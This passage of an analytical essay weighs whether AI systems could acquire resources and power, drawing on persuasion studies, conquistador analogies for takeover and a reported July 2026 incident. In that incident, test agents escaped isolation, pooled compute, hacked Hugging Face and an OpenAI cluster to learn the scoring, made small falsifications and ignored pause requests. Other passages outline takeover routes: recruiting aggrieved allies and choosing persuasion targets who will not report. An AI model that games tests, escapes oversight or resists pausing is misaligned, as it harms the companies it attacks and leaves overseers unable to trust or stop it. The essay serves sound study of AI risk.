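An AI may never have to acquire its first resources itself, because people already give resources to AI systems. Karnofsky's argument from numbers starts with chips that somebody has already bought. Training compute grew fourfold a year between about 2012 and 2023, which is about a thousandfold every five years. Developers funded this growth because they expected larger models to be more useful, and no AI had to scheme to get it.

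Tools and access matter as well as chips. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a database or an outside service can change what a system can do even if the model stays the same. A model that could only describe a bank transfer can make one once somebody connects it to the bank. Operators may expand a system's role over time, so its restrictions on the first day are incomplete evidence of its restrictions a year later.

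People also hand work over to AI because they can't do it themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that this was too much for people to read. The investigators had good reason to be careful about trusting AI, but they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

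So people are removing much of the constraint themselves, at least for compute and access. Carlsmith adds that competition makes this hard to stop, because a cautious developer who accepts extra costs or a less capable system may lose ground to a reckless one. But the resources people hand over make an AI powerful in its own right only if it can use them for its own purposes and people can't, or won't, take them back. A planner who drives the firm's vans, for example, doesn't own them, and if she took one for herself, the firm would want it back.

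### Getting resources through people

Much of what an AI lacks is controlled by people who could be persuaded to share it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead.

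Ordinary members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament managed 7.2 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, and AI managed about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. These debaters reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

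When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words a message and a human typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits it had beaten them, producing 294 words almost at once while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying much more information, not by choosing its words better. A supporter of the resource objection could call this an advantage in resources, since the AI could write more words. But it's a resource that every AI system has in abundance and no human can acquire by practising.

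In the last experiment, which involved real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

This is good evidence that there is room to improve on human persuasion, but giving to a well-known charity is very different from giving an AI the password to a data centre. The experiments were private conversations in which participants had no colleague to consult and heard nobody argue the other side. The AI's lead over people was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and an engineer who guards a data centre should know a lot about attempts to obtain passwords by deception.

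An AI can have the same conversation with many people at once. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to do something illegal for it, it would have a hundred helpers. But if one in a hundred reported the conversation, the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to choose its targets much more carefully, or ask for things that nobody would think to report.

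### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small forces have sometimes gained enormous power over people who had far more resources. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses such cases to argue against what he considers a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which nobody can conquer the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and helped to bring down the Aztec Empire within a few years. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Inca Empire in Peru, partly by kidnapping its emperor. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo grants that the invaders had better weapons but doubts that this was enough for them to win. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them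 all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He attributes the rest of the invaders' success to strategy and diplomacy. They came from countries with long experience of conquest, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example.

Critics reply that the conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox, measles and other illnesses from Europe and Asia killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity. Kokotajlo answers that disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had already lived with the same illnesses. He also argues that an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would still have been far stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. One critic responds that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses much more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command also collapses. Kokotajlo at one point limited his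 conclusion to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading several books on the conquests.

He may also have underestimated the weapons. One military historian describes the military technology of the Americas as thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. Small groups of Spanish horsemen repeatedly scattered thousands of soldiers who had never faced cavalry. Later Inca forces, which had become used to horses, did better in open battle. This suggests that much of the advantage came from surprise, which faded, but by then the invaders had taken over the government in Peru.

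Cortés's allies matter most for the question of resources. He had 500 men of his own, and he defeated the Aztec Empire by recruiting local people who already wanted to fight it. By Kokotajlo's account, they made up about 98 percent of his army. Robert Clive did something similar in Bengal in 1757, when he persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides at the Battle of Plassey. His employer, the East India Company, later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

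An AI could also look for allies with grievances, and it might start as an adviser to one side in a human conflict. Kokotajlo suggests that such an AI could end up as the real ruler if its side won and came to depend on it. The AI would need people who thought they were using it and an advantage over its opponents comparable to Pizarro's, but it wouldn't need miraculous weapons.

However, we can't infer from three successful conquests how often such attempts fail. Kokotajlo himself worries that the conquerors may just have been lucky, though he finds it hard to believe that so much luck came to two neighbouring countries at about the same time. Japan faced a large technological gap in the 1850s, but it modernised its army and economy and was not conquered. The Aztecs and Incas knew nothing about Spain before its soldiers arrived, whereas people have been studying and arguing about AI for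 decades. The human conquerors could also live off the land, while an AI would need its allies to keep the electricity on.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents took resources that nobody had offered them. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

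Some of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found those answers. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

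The agents organised themselves well enough to do things that none of them could have done alone. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments because the information would help the rest. OpenAI had paid for all the computing power but had allotted it in small portions to tests that it intended to run separately. The agents pooled these portions, which amounts to acquiring compute without buying, renting or building anything.

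The agents also ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of at least one, and copied a limited amount of private data. They had begun running code there about three days after their first messages. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

People had chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what this meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, but the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

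The agents didn't keep what they had taken. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company then began to stop the remaining tests. It later locked away the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI says the agents obtained "no improvement on evaluation score".

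The incident therefore undermines the idea that an AI has only the resources people assign to it. It also counts against Gans's reassuring assumption, because nobody had to build a separate AI that specialised in gaining power. Agents given ordinary test questions began to collect passwords and access because these were useful. There were also traces of Gans's problem, as the agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and sometimes replaced their own goals with other agents' goals.

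It is much less clear how long an AI could keep stolen resources. These agents were trying to pass a test, and most of their deception was aimed at the scoring program. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. An AI that made a serious effort to hide from people might have lasted longer, but it would also have had to keep its access after the owners changed their passwords and find somewhere to run after OpenAI stopped the tests. The attack involved little of what an AI would need for lasting control of the physical world, such as workers or a power supply.

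METR's investigation also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had incomplete records of the agents' activity, and didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes otherwise.

### Opponents who have more

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power fits the end of the incident well. The agents were capable enough to break into two companies' systems, but their power lasted only until people reacted. If capability and power are separate, people can build very capable AI and still decide how much power each system gets. The distinction fits the beginning of the incident less well, because OpenAI had decided that these agents would have no internet access, and they used their capability to get it. People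 can withhold power from a capable system only if it can't get past their security measures.

Defenders also start with more of almost every resource. They own the buildings, the electricity supply and nearly all the chips, and they have police forces and courts. Carlsmith expects them to have good AI of their own, including systems built only to detect or block dangerous behaviour. An AI's chances therefore depend on how capable it is compared with its opposition. An AI that could break into any computer of 2021 might fail against the defences of 2035.

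This advantage is real, but it doesn't protect every target equally, because greater resources help only where somebody is using them. Defenders have to cover thousands of systems, and an attacker can concentrate on one they have neglected. OpenAI had some of the world's best engineers and far more compute than its test agents, but it still took eight days to notice an attack from its own machines.

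Human extinction would be far harder to bring about than a break-in. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and conditions and can adapt. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail, and evidence that one kind of attempt would fail isn't evidence that the others would. An AI that depended on people to run its power stations would also have to replace those people before killing them, or it would soon lose power. These are strong reasons to doubt scenarios in which a clever program with few resources kills everyone.

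The power argument can still succeed without extinction, since its conclusion is that people permanently lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen without a disaster, as people hand over one important decision after another until they have no realistic way to take any of them back. The AI would need no factory or army of its own, because people who had come to depend on its machines would keep them running. But delegation alone doesn't make the loss of control permanent. A government that uses AI to set its budget can still keep the right to overrule it and enough trained staff to do the work without it.

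### Limiting access to compute

If a shortage of compute holds AI back, people can deliberately keep compute scarce. A government could limit how much anyone may use to train a single system, or require data centres to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects made in factories so expensive that few companies can build one. Gans likewise concludes that controlling resources is central to limiting the harm AI could do, and mentions proposals to prevent AI systems from owning property.

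Limiting an AI's access to chips is a strong safeguard if the resource objection is right and an AI can do little without a great many of them. But if an AI could get a hundred times as much out of the same chips, it might already be dangerous below the limit.

In the July incident, agents that each had only a small allowance got around the limit by pooling their allowances. Enforcing a limit on the size of each job would therefore require checking whether separate jobs were working together. Training limits also do little about existing systems, since the chips that trained a model can run a vast number of copies of it.

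Compute is useful for defence too. After the incident, OpenAI said it would use significantly more compute to monitor its models' reasoning, and that it would also isolate its agents better and restrict their internet access. A limit on compute that applied equally to monitoring would weaken the people it was meant to protect, so the rules would have to distinguish between uses. Companies would then have a reason to describe their work as safety research.

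Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem, because it lets developers do more with the compute they are allowed. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 1 million chip-hours today, and a government sets the limit just below that. If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same system will take about 167,000 chip-hours next year and about 4,600 in three years. To keep it out of reach, the government would have to lower the limit just as fast, until the rule covered universities and small firms. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year instead, the system would take about 37,000 chip-hours after three years.

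A limit might also slow this progress by preventing experiments and large training runs, unless researchers responded by finding methods that need fewer chips. If progress does not slow, a limit set at a hundredth of what a dangerous system needs today would keep that system out of reach for only about two and a half years.
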